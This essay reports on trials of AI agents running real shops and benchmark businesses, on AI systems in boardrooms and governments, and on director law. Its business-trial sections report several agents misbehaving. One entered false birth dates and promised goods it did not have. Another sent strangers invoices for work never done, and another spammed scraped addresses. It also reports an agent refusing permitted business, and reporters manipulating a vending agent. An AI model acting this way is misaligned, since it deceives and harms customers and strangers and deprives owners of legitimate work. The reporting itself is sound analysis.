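The minister could avoid most of these problems by setting w in public and leaving the forecasts to the AI. The closure would then follow by calculation, much like a loan approval once the bank has chosen its payoffs. The better-than-human requirement makes sense for the forecasts, because the government can compare them with those of its own staff. The requirement doesn't help determine who should choose w, so a government that let an AI choose it would have to do so for some other reason, such as cost, speed or fear of blame.

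Fear of blame could be a strong reason. Few ministers would want to announce that a rural death counts as 1.2 city deaths. If an AI recommends closing the rural hospital, they don't have to say it. A minister who reads only the recommendation may not realise that the AI has chosen a value for w.

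## Real businesses placed under an AI manager

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents real money and told them to run small businesses. A shop owner sees the results of decisions much sooner than a health minister does, because a run of bad ones can empty the bank account within months. The trials also include things that the simulations left out, such as employees who ignore instructions. The decisions are far smaller than an acquisition, but choosing what to sell and whom to dismiss still takes judgment.

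### Vending machines

Project Vend began in early 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. By Anthropic's account, the model sold metal cubes below cost, ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15, and gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of the shop's customers.

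Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, describes similar faults. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned poorly over longer periods and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

Less than a year later, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had done so well that it became boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Newer models could explain the improvement. But Petersson was assessing his own company's work, and he did not compare the machine with one run by a person. Fortune also describes the experiment as a business with no human input, while the safety report describes regular interventions. When staff correct an agent's mistakes, the profits partly reflect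 the staff's judgment.

### A shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna much more to decide. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open the shop and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It kept watch through security cameras and dealt with people by email and phone.

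The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April and sold books, games, prints and candles. Within weeks Luna had ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report by the news site SFGATE that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

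In December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) included a photograph of Luna's screen in the shop, which showed an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that was the bank balance, nearly three-quarters of the original money had been spent, though some of it would have gone toward stock and fittings.

It is hard to tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Andon Labs signed the lease, and even a well-run shop can lose money if its rent is too high for its foot traffic.

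Publicity also makes the sales hard to interpret. Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of The New York Times. An ordinary gift shop wouldn't get that attention, so early sales may have overstated demand for what Luna had chosen. But some people who came to see an AI-run shop may not have intended to buy anything.

### The dismissal in August

Luna hired three people before it dismissed anyone, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. One of them arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Luna warned the worker and arranged extra training, but took no action under the worker's contract.

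Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Andon Labs had more authority over this firing than was suggested by news reports that called it the first time an AI had fired a human. The company decided that the lateness needed attention, told Luna where to look, asked a question that almost any manager would have answered the same way, and kept the final approval. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, likewise thought that the people behind the project had led Luna to its decision.

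After months of delay, Luna rushed to find a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. Petersson has also warned that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, which could make them worse bosses. Luna made the opposite mistake by tolerating the worker's lateness for too long. One dismissal is not enough to predict how a later model would treat its staff, and Luna had moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2 by December.

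The worker also had more protection than most employees of a new shop. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the trial provides little evidence of how Luna would have acted with full power over wages and jobs.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full control over the operations of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocking the café, although it had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas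 put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an encouraging account of the café's first two weeks, but while Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café paid suppliers about $15,000 and took in about $9,000. A café typically spends around a third of its sales on food and drink, which would have been about $3,000. Some of the $15,000 may have paid for opening stock that would last for months, but the café would also have had to pay wages and rent.

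Andon Labs later switched Mona to a different model. The change is reasonable for a company that wants its café to succeed, but it makes the results harder to use as evidence. If the café's finances improve, the new model may be a better manager, the staff may have learned which orders to question, or Mona may have stopped buying things that a new café needs only once.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

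On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published results from its Make Me a Million benchmark, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. The agents had to think of something to sell, build a website and find customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and that the agents could create further agents to help them.

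The rules barred unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The agents also could not sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot. The 15 businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
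| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

The spending figures are revenue plus losses and do not include the cost of running the models.

Fable's two best-selling businesses were one that prepared energy-code reports for builders, with $316 in sales, and one that printed funeral programmes at short notice, with $338. The funeral business spent about $841 to get its two sales and lost $503, more than any other business. That was half of Fable's total loss, according to Andon Labs' figures for the individual businesses. With only five businesses per model, Astra's lead over Fable could easily be due to chance. Neon's deficit against Astra is harder to attribute to chance because all of Neon's businesses lost at least $130.

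Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little, an average of $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs said that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", although an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it.

A profit score over such a short period can reward inaction even when an owner would want the agent to act. Suppose that testing a product costs $200 in advertising, and that one product in ten then earns $5,000 over a year. On average, each test makes the owner $300. But if hardly any of the $5,000 arrives within 77 hours, the benchmark will record a loss of about $200 for nearly every test, and an agent that tests nothing will rank first.

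Caution can still be good judgment, since turning down bad projects is part of a manager's job. An owner who planned to close the business after 77 hours would rather get back $911 of each $1,000 from Astra than $797 from Fable. But *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data.

Astra's advertising budget could not have produced much data about any one idea. Fable turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into sales, which implies about 650 clicks and total spending of roughly $2.60 per click. At that price, $65 buys 25 clicks. Businesses run by people typically turn about 4% of clicks into sales, and even at that rate, 25 clicks would produce no sales about 36% of the time.

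Fable came closer to a working business than its second place suggests. If 4% of its clicks had led to sales, with the same average order value, its revenue would have been about $1,640. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would have lost an average of about $14 each, before the cost of filling the extra orders. Andon Labs concluded that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

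### Following the rules, or getting things done

The three models also handled obstacles differently. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away business it could have taken. Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

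Some of these obstacles exist because companies design their sign-up forms for people. An AI agent has no birth date to enter, so it has to ask for help, give up or lie. An owner who judges agents by how rarely they ask for help may end up choosing one that lies.

A trial with looser rules led to much worse behaviour. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made no sales. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to send strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts.

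Andon Labs tested different models, so its rule against unsolicited messages may not be the reason its agents behaved better. But Bottleneck Labs' loose goal, like the one in Vending-Bench, may have encouraged the misconduct.

The trial also gives some idea of the computing costs that Andon Labs left out. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 running its seven agents for three days, or about $400 each. If the agents in Andon Labs' trial cost as much, each one's computing bill was more than twice the average loss of $183. At $133 a day, an agent costs about as much as a person who works eight hours at $17 an hour, so an AI manager is not clearly cheaper than a human one for a very small business.

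### Memory, manipulation, initiative and demand

Some of these failures should be easier to fix than others. Luna forgot its attendance policy, but ordinary software could show an agent the shop's rules at the start of each day, count late arrivals and send an alert after the third. These fixes work because somebody already knows which rule matters. They would not help an agent remember why it had chosen a supplier six months earlier, unless it had written down the reason.

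Manipulation is harder to prevent because it often looks like ordinary business. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine run by an AI agent in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot reports that the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock and that the machine went bankrupt.

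A till that blocked sales below cost would have prevented much of this, but it would also stop an agent from clearing stock that nobody wants, such as surplus candles.

Employees can also test an agent's authority. The worker who had been late asked Luna to let them use the company card for a snack run. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker went anyway. A human manager on site could have taken back the card.

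Agents also often failed to look for useful work. Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents spent more than half their time asleep, meaning paused until a time they had set themselves, and one called Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting is harmless only when there is no work, and a business with no customers has plenty to do. An owner could wake the agent every hour, but this would not give it a better idea of what to try.

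Even a good manager can fail for lack of demand. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest balance in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where the program supplies the customers. In the real trial, all 12 sales came through Google's advertisements, so the agents had to pay to attract customers. Human owners face the same problem, and after 77 hours it is hard to tell whether weak sales come from a poor product, a poor advertisement or an unlucky week.

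### Advice to Kenyan business owners

An owner could instead keep control and ask an AI for advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports a five-month experiment that randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI mentor based on GPT-4, which answered questions over WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. The mentor had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

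Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers traced the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. For example, a struggling owner might be told to cut prices, advertise more and add a new product, but be unable to afford any of them. A more successful owner might recognise that only one of the three suited the business.

This counts against the idea that weak managers have the most to gain from AI, because an owner with little business sense also has trouble telling an AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. A struggling owner could in principle do better by letting the AI decide than by taking its advice, because the owner would no longer be choosing badly among its suggestions. But some agents also seem to choose badly, judging by Mona's canned tomatoes. Otis and colleagues did not test full delegation, and they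 used GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models.

A successful owner has a different reason to keep control. If the 15% gain came from the owner's good judgment about which advice to follow, the owner could lose that gain by handing the business to an AI.

### How a new human owner would have done

Andon Market's losses by December are not clear evidence that Luna manages worse than a typical first-time shopkeeper, because many new human owners would have lost money too. About a fifth of new American businesses close within their first year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and many survivors take longer than eight months to make a profit. In the 77-hour trial, most people with $1,000 and no existing product would probably also have lost money.

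A human beginner would make different mistakes, though. Someone opening a café might misjudge the rent or hire a friend, but would be unlikely to order 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. People also have to live with the consequences if their shop fails, so they have a reason to deal with a worker's repeated lateness without being reminded. But they need an income from the business, while an agent costs only its computing.

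Comparing human-run and AI-run businesses directly would be fairly cheap. In Andon Labs' trial, the losses of businesses run by the same model had a standard deviation of about $120. If human-run businesses varied as much, a trial with roughly 25 human owners and 25 AI managers, each running one business, would detect a $100 difference in average profit about 80% of the time. At $1,000 each, the 50 businesses would need $50,000 to start, half of what Luna received for one shop. The trial should last much longer than 77 hours, so that an agent could not come out ahead just by waiting.

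Starting with a business that already has customers would also help, because its past results would provide a baseline. The AI company Skyfall has proposed something close to this: buying an existing firm and installing an AI as its chief executive. The test would still cover only one firm, and a change of management often changes results, whoever takes over. But an established firm would have long-serving employees and regular customers whom the AI could lose, and its results would depend less on whether anyone wanted its product.

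These trials are weaker evidence about when ordinary owners will delegate, because Andon Labs put Luna and Mona in charge to learn how AI managers behave, and it gains research and publicity even when a shop loses money. In September it announced it was opening its platform for AI-run companies to others. Owners who put their own savings into a business on that platform would have to decide whether an AI manager was good enough for them.

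## Surveys and cases from boardrooms and governments

Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of shops to see what they would do. Boards and governments that bring AI into their decisions have other motives, often including publicity, and they tend to announce the system's title without explaining its powers. How much they have delegated depends on what the system may decide, who can overrule it and whether it has ever changed an outcome.

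### VITAL, from a vote to a veto

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that invests in biotechnology, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. According to the fund's *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), VITAL had already informed two investments. The partners gave it "an equal vote on investment decisions" to signal that they eventually wanted it to allocate a portfolio by itself.

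Three years later the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, described a different arrangement in a newspaper interview, reprinted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He said VITAL was only an observer, but the board had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not support. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* still says VITAL has full voting power, but calls it "really just a faster data analyst".

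If the board kept to this agreement, VITAL had more power as an observer than it would have had as a voter. Suppose five people and VITAL vote on an investment that needs four of the six votes. VITAL's vote matters only if the people are split three to two in favour. With a veto, it can also block an investment that all five want. But VITAL could not make the board invest, and the directors could end the agreement at any time.

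Kaminskiy said VITAL had saved the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of "overhyped projects", but did not name any. He also said that about 96% of drugs fail in clinical trials. At that rate, a program that always predicted failure would be right about 96% of the time. VITAL probably did not need good judgment to be useful to this board, which mainly wanted something to restrain its enthusiasm.

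Other boards could give an AI a veto without agreeing to it. Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024) describes a concern that directors will rely on an AI so heavily that they stop acting against its advice.

### Aiden Insight, an observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI called Aiden Insight as a board observer in February 2024. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence board observer appointed by International Holding board of directors* describes the position as non-voting, so Aiden cannot decide anything at a board meeting and the directors can ignore it.

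Aiden first attended a board meeting on 6 May 2024. IHC said it analysed decades of business data and helped the board make well-informed decisions, but did not name any decision that Aiden changed. A later press release said that Aiden also worked with senior executives and was "executing strategic tasks". That could mean anything from preparing a chart to choosing which companies to consider buying, which would give Aiden more influence between meetings than at them.

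IHC also had a commercial reason to make Aiden sound important, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both IHC and G42, the technology company that developed Aiden with Microsoft.

### SKAI, a voting director in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, owns many of the country's largest companies, including its railway and its main oil and uranium producers. On 26 September 2025, the government, its only shareholder, elected an AI called SKAI to the board. A few days later, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a voting independent director that would make governance more transparent. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

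The board votes on large matters, such as the fund's budget, bond issues and the purchase or sale of companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* states that a simple majority decides. SKAI has one vote and joined six human directors, so if everyone votes, it can change the result only when the other six split three to three. The government can remove SKAI at any time.

SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October 2025. According to the official account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), it reported figures on purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75% in a year. The account mentions no disagreement or close vote. One of the figures looks wrong, since it has the fund's companies signing 414 contracts with 516 producers in the previous year. Either SKAI or the press office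 could have made the mistake, but nobody corrected it before publication.

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. SKAI attended six of the seven meetings held after its election that year. None of its votes is known to have changed an outcome.

People also control much of what goes into SKAI's vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that human operators have to upload its documents and set up its participation. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee ballot, and Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. An operator who left out an awkward report could influence the vote without SKAI or the other directors noticing.

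The fund's descriptions of SKAI have become more modest. It announced SKAI as an independent director, but *Board of Directors*, in Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report for 2025, does not count SKAI among the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, in the national railway's 2026 draft share prospectus on HKEXnews, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". Birchall reports that the financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law.

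Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that the authorities detained the fund's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The president then ordered another overhaul of the fund, which he called "a symbol of economic inefficiency". This does not prove that SKAI failed, because the alleged conduct may never have come before the board. But a director that sees only the documents people give it would have difficulty discovering what those people want to hide.

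### Boards that use AI without giving it a seat

Most boards that use AI give it no title. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that its directors and executives use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse papers. Birchall reports that a director at another company asks an AI to argue against every proposed acquisition. People still make the decisions in these cases, although planning the agenda influences what they discuss.

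Some boards have reportedly gone further and used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. An AI in that role decides the closest questions, whereas SKAI's vote could do so only if the six other members were evenly split. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall about the practice but didn't say how many boards had done it. It may be rare, and a chair might ask the AI only after privately deciding.

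Accounts of the same system can also differ on its formal role. BasisPoint Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* describes Maia, an AI at the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, as a member of the investment committee. Index.vn's *AI could become a board member in future corporations* says Maia supports the committee. Neither explains what happens when Maia and the committee disagree, which would reveal more about Maia's authority than either description does.

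### What executives tell pollsters

The Harris Poll conducted the best-known survey on the subject for Dataiku, which sells AI software. Dataiku reported that 94% of the 500 chief executives surveyed think AI could give them "equal or better" advice than at least one of their directors. Reports of this finding usually leave out "equal". The other sponsors in the table also sell AI products to businesses.

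| Sponsor and year | Who answered | Statement | Share agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataiku, 2025 | About 500 chief executives of large American and European companies | An AI agent could give equal or better advice than a human board member | 94% |
| SAP, 2025 | 300 senior executives of large American companies | They would drop a decision they had planned because of AI's analysis | 44% |
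| SAP, 2025 | The same executives | They would trust AI to make business decisions for them | 38% |
| Board Intelligence, 2026 | More than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs | Their board is actively reviewing which decisions people should keep | 49% of directors |

The 94% may reflect only each board's weakest member, not the whole board. Suppose AI gave better advice than 27% of all directors and worse advice than the rest, and those 27% were scattered at random across boards of nine. About 94% of boards would then have at least one director whom AI could beat.

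Chief executives also have a personal stake when they judge directors, who can dismiss them. One told the head of Diligent, a board software company, that he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI, and asked whether it could cost half as much as a director. He said he wanted "to make them nervous", Birchall reports. Most directors, however, still consider AI peripheral to their work, INSEAD Knowledge found.

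Far fewer executives say they would let AI decide than say it could give good advice, though these results come from different surveys. None of the surveys asked what executives had delegated to AI. Executives risk nothing by telling a pollster that AI deserves trust, and a vendor has little reason to publish a poll in which most executives say it doesn't. These polls are therefore weak evidence of how much executives delegate to AI, and of whether they would require it to be better than people first.

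### A minister in Albania and a cabinet adviser in the Emirates

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he remained answerable for anything it did and could overrule it. BasisPoint Insight nevertheless describes Diella as formally appointed to the cabinet.

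Rama said decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step. No company is known to have won or lost a contract because of Diella's judgment. In October Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to do the ordinary staff work of following debates and suggesting replies.

In December 2025 the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender rigging. There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but the case exposes a weakness in the plan, because an AI can take tenders away from corrupt officials only if those officials do not control the AI.

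In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws, which officials expected to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June the government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, from January 2026. The system has no vote, but it could still gain real authority over legislation if ministers routinely approved its drafts, and it would be hard to make lawmaking 70% faster if they studied every clause.

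### Regulations and contracts in the United States

In 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to decide which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported that the program marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

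The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and no information about the department's staff, yet relied on it to determine which services the department could provide itself. It also misread the value of around 1,100 contracts as $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. The programmer told ProPublica that nobody should simply do what the code recommended. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts, and it cancelled far fewer than the program had marked.

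Even with a careful review, the program had some authority because it chose which contracts had to be justified. Staff could take a useful contract off the list, but they had less reason to look for a wasteful one that was not on it. Nobody has published a comparison of the program's list with the contracts that officials would have picked without it.

The clearest evidence that officials may accept merely adequate work from AI comes from the Department of Transportation. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini, so that work that takes months would take minutes or days. According to meeting notes, its top lawyer told staff "We want good enough" and said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

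Some employees objected that mistakes in such rules could lead to deaths. Officials would still have to sign each regulation, and most would go through public comment, so the department was not proposing to let Gemini make law alone. The lawyer's argument was about speed, and would hold even if Gemini's rules were no better than the staff's.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government replacing officials' work with a worse system. The scheme used a simple formula, not modern AI, to calculate how much each person owed, an amount defined by law rather than left to judgment. It still shows how a government can adopt a bad system and defend it for years.

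Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Officials had long compared people's reported earnings with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, officials usually asked the person or the employer for payslips before claiming a debt. From 2015 the government increasingly automated this work. Unless the person supplied other evidence, the new system divided annual income from an employer evenly across the fortnights of the period worked, often the whole year, and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

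Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports no income. The formula averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the formula produces an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

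Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, which people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year rarely have. To correct a mistake, claimants had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. The system was cheap for the department partly because it moved the checking to people who had less time and information.

The department expected the scheme to save about A$1.2 billion. This target gave it little reason to look for errors, because each false debt counted as a success until somebody disproved it. If the woman in the example gave up and paid, the scheme's figures improved by A$5,850.

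In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2017 members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that such debts were unlawful. The department continued the scheme without challenging their reasoning in court. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion, which the department never asked it to finalise. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case.

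A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government had to repay the money and cancel the remaining debts, which eliminated the savings that had justified the scheme.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims. It found that officials had misled the body that investigates complaints about government, and that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding about him.

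Robodebt met neither the better-than-human nor the good-enough requirement. The government delegated to it because it was cheaper and ministers could present it as acceptable. If officials can keep using a formula for years when a single example shows its error, they could probably keep using a faulty language model for longer, because it would give a different, plausible reason for each decision. A modern model could also have done much better than the formula, for instance by noticing that the woman's wages stopped when her benefits began.

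### Private advice

A leader can ask a chatbot for advice without a decree or savings estimate. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion, asking, for example, what others had done and whether the opposite might be right. Critics objected that nobody had voted for a chatbot. But asking for counterarguments can improve a leader's judgment, and his spokesman said he did not share sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell whether a prime minister forms his own view before he consults a chatbot.

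*Who's in Charge?* examines how people hand over judgment in private. Its researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for cases in which users might let the model make moral judgments for them or accept its advice on an action that depended on their own values. Some users asked for exact messages to send to a partner, appeared to send them unchanged and came back for more. A few later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

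The most common severe cases, in which a conversation could badly distort a user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Severe cases of handing over values or actions were rarer still. These cases were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health, so the study cannot show how often executives let a model decide. It also mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could not see what users did afterwards.

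Two of its findings are still relevant to organisations. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave ratings could explain this. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than average. A company that chooses its AI adviser by what its managers like could therefore end up with the one that takes over most of their thinking.

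Delegation can also happen on a very small scale. A manager who asks an AI system how to answer a union's demand and sends its reply unchanged has delegated a judgment, and the only record is the chat history.

### Influence without a vote

AI systems have gained more real authority than formal authority, though the public evidence does not establish how much more. SKAI has a disputed vote that is not known to have affected any decision, and Diella's powers belong to the prime minister. A program with no title selected which of the veterans' contracts officials should consider cancelling, and the directors gave VITAL its strongest power by agreement among themselves.

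The known cases are a biased sample. A company that gives an AI a board seat wants attention and has reason to exaggerate the AI's influence, while a chief executive who follows a chatbot's advice has reason to hide it, at least until boards accept the practice as normal. Public cases therefore probably overstate what AI does in the few boardrooms where it has a formal role and miss much of what it does elsewhere.

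Even complete voting records would not show whether the directors are following SKAI. If SKAI voted with the majority every time, it might instead have learned from 17 years of decisions what this board likes to approve. The fund could find out by having directors write down their votes before they see SKAI's analysis, and then counting how many change their minds.

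## What company and investment law requires of human decision-makers

Company law has strict rules about who may be a director, which is why SKAI's board seat in Kazakhstan is in dispute, but far fewer about where a director's opinions must come from. For example, it doesn't usually require board members to write down their votes before reading an AI's analysis. Investment law similarly holds a person or firm responsible for each choice and mostly leaves the method to them. A company or fund can therefore give an AI system a lot of real authority without breaking any rule, as long as the right people keep the formal authority.

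### Who may be a director

Delaware's rules matter most in the United States because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board with one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", so companies and AI systems can't be directors. The rule doesn't stop the board from letting officers run the business, or those officers from using AI.

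The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others can be companies. An AI system cannot be a director because it is not a legal person, but a company that uses AI for all its decisions could be. Under section 173, however, every director "must exercise independent judgment", so directors may take advice but may not simply do as they are told. The section makes an exception for conduct that the company's constitution authorises, so shareholders might try to use the constitution to require directors to follow an AI. Directors would still owe the separate duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence in section 174.

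Germany allows only natural persons with full legal capacity on a stock corporation's management board. Section 76 of its Stock Corporation Act also requires the board to manage the company on its own responsibility. German lawyers generally take this to mean that the board cannot hand the company's leadership to anyone or anything else, including a consultant or a machine.

### Relying on experts

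All three countries let directors rely on other people. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also covers advice from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose that person with reasonable care.

An AI system is probably not a "person" here. A board can get around this by having the finance chief or a consulting firm present the AI's analysis as their own. The directors are then relying on a human, who may not understand the analysis any better than they do.

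In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about executive pay at Disney, Delaware's Supreme Court listed ways directors can lose the protection they get for relying on an expert. They lose it, for example, if they did not actually rely on the expert, or if they overlooked something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a stricter test in 2011. Board members who rely on legal advice must give all the facts to a qualified, independent adviser and then check that the answer is plausible. After one trader's hidden losses ruined Barings, a British bank, a court in Britain ruled that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it.

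### The director who takes five minutes

A director can satisfy the natural-person rule in all three countries even if her company's AI supplies all of the judgment. For example, the AI might propose 50 major decisions a year, including acquisitions, and she might approve every one after reading its summary for five minutes. This would take her a little over four hours a year.

| | Delaware | United Kingdom | Germany |
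| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may be a director | Humans only | At least one human | Humans only |
| Main weakness in her position | She barely informed herself | She did not use independent judgment | She did not check plausibility |
| Who has to prove their case about her care | Whoever sues her | Whoever sues her | The director |

The closest Delaware precedent is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation, without reading the merger agreement. The court found them grossly negligent even though the sale price was well above the market price.

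The next year, however, Delaware let corporations use their charters to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones have done so. That protection does not cover bad faith, so shareholders who wanted damages from the five-minute director would usually have to show that she knew she was neglecting her job. A long record of approving proposals unread might persuade a court of that, but one bad acquisition probably wouldn't.

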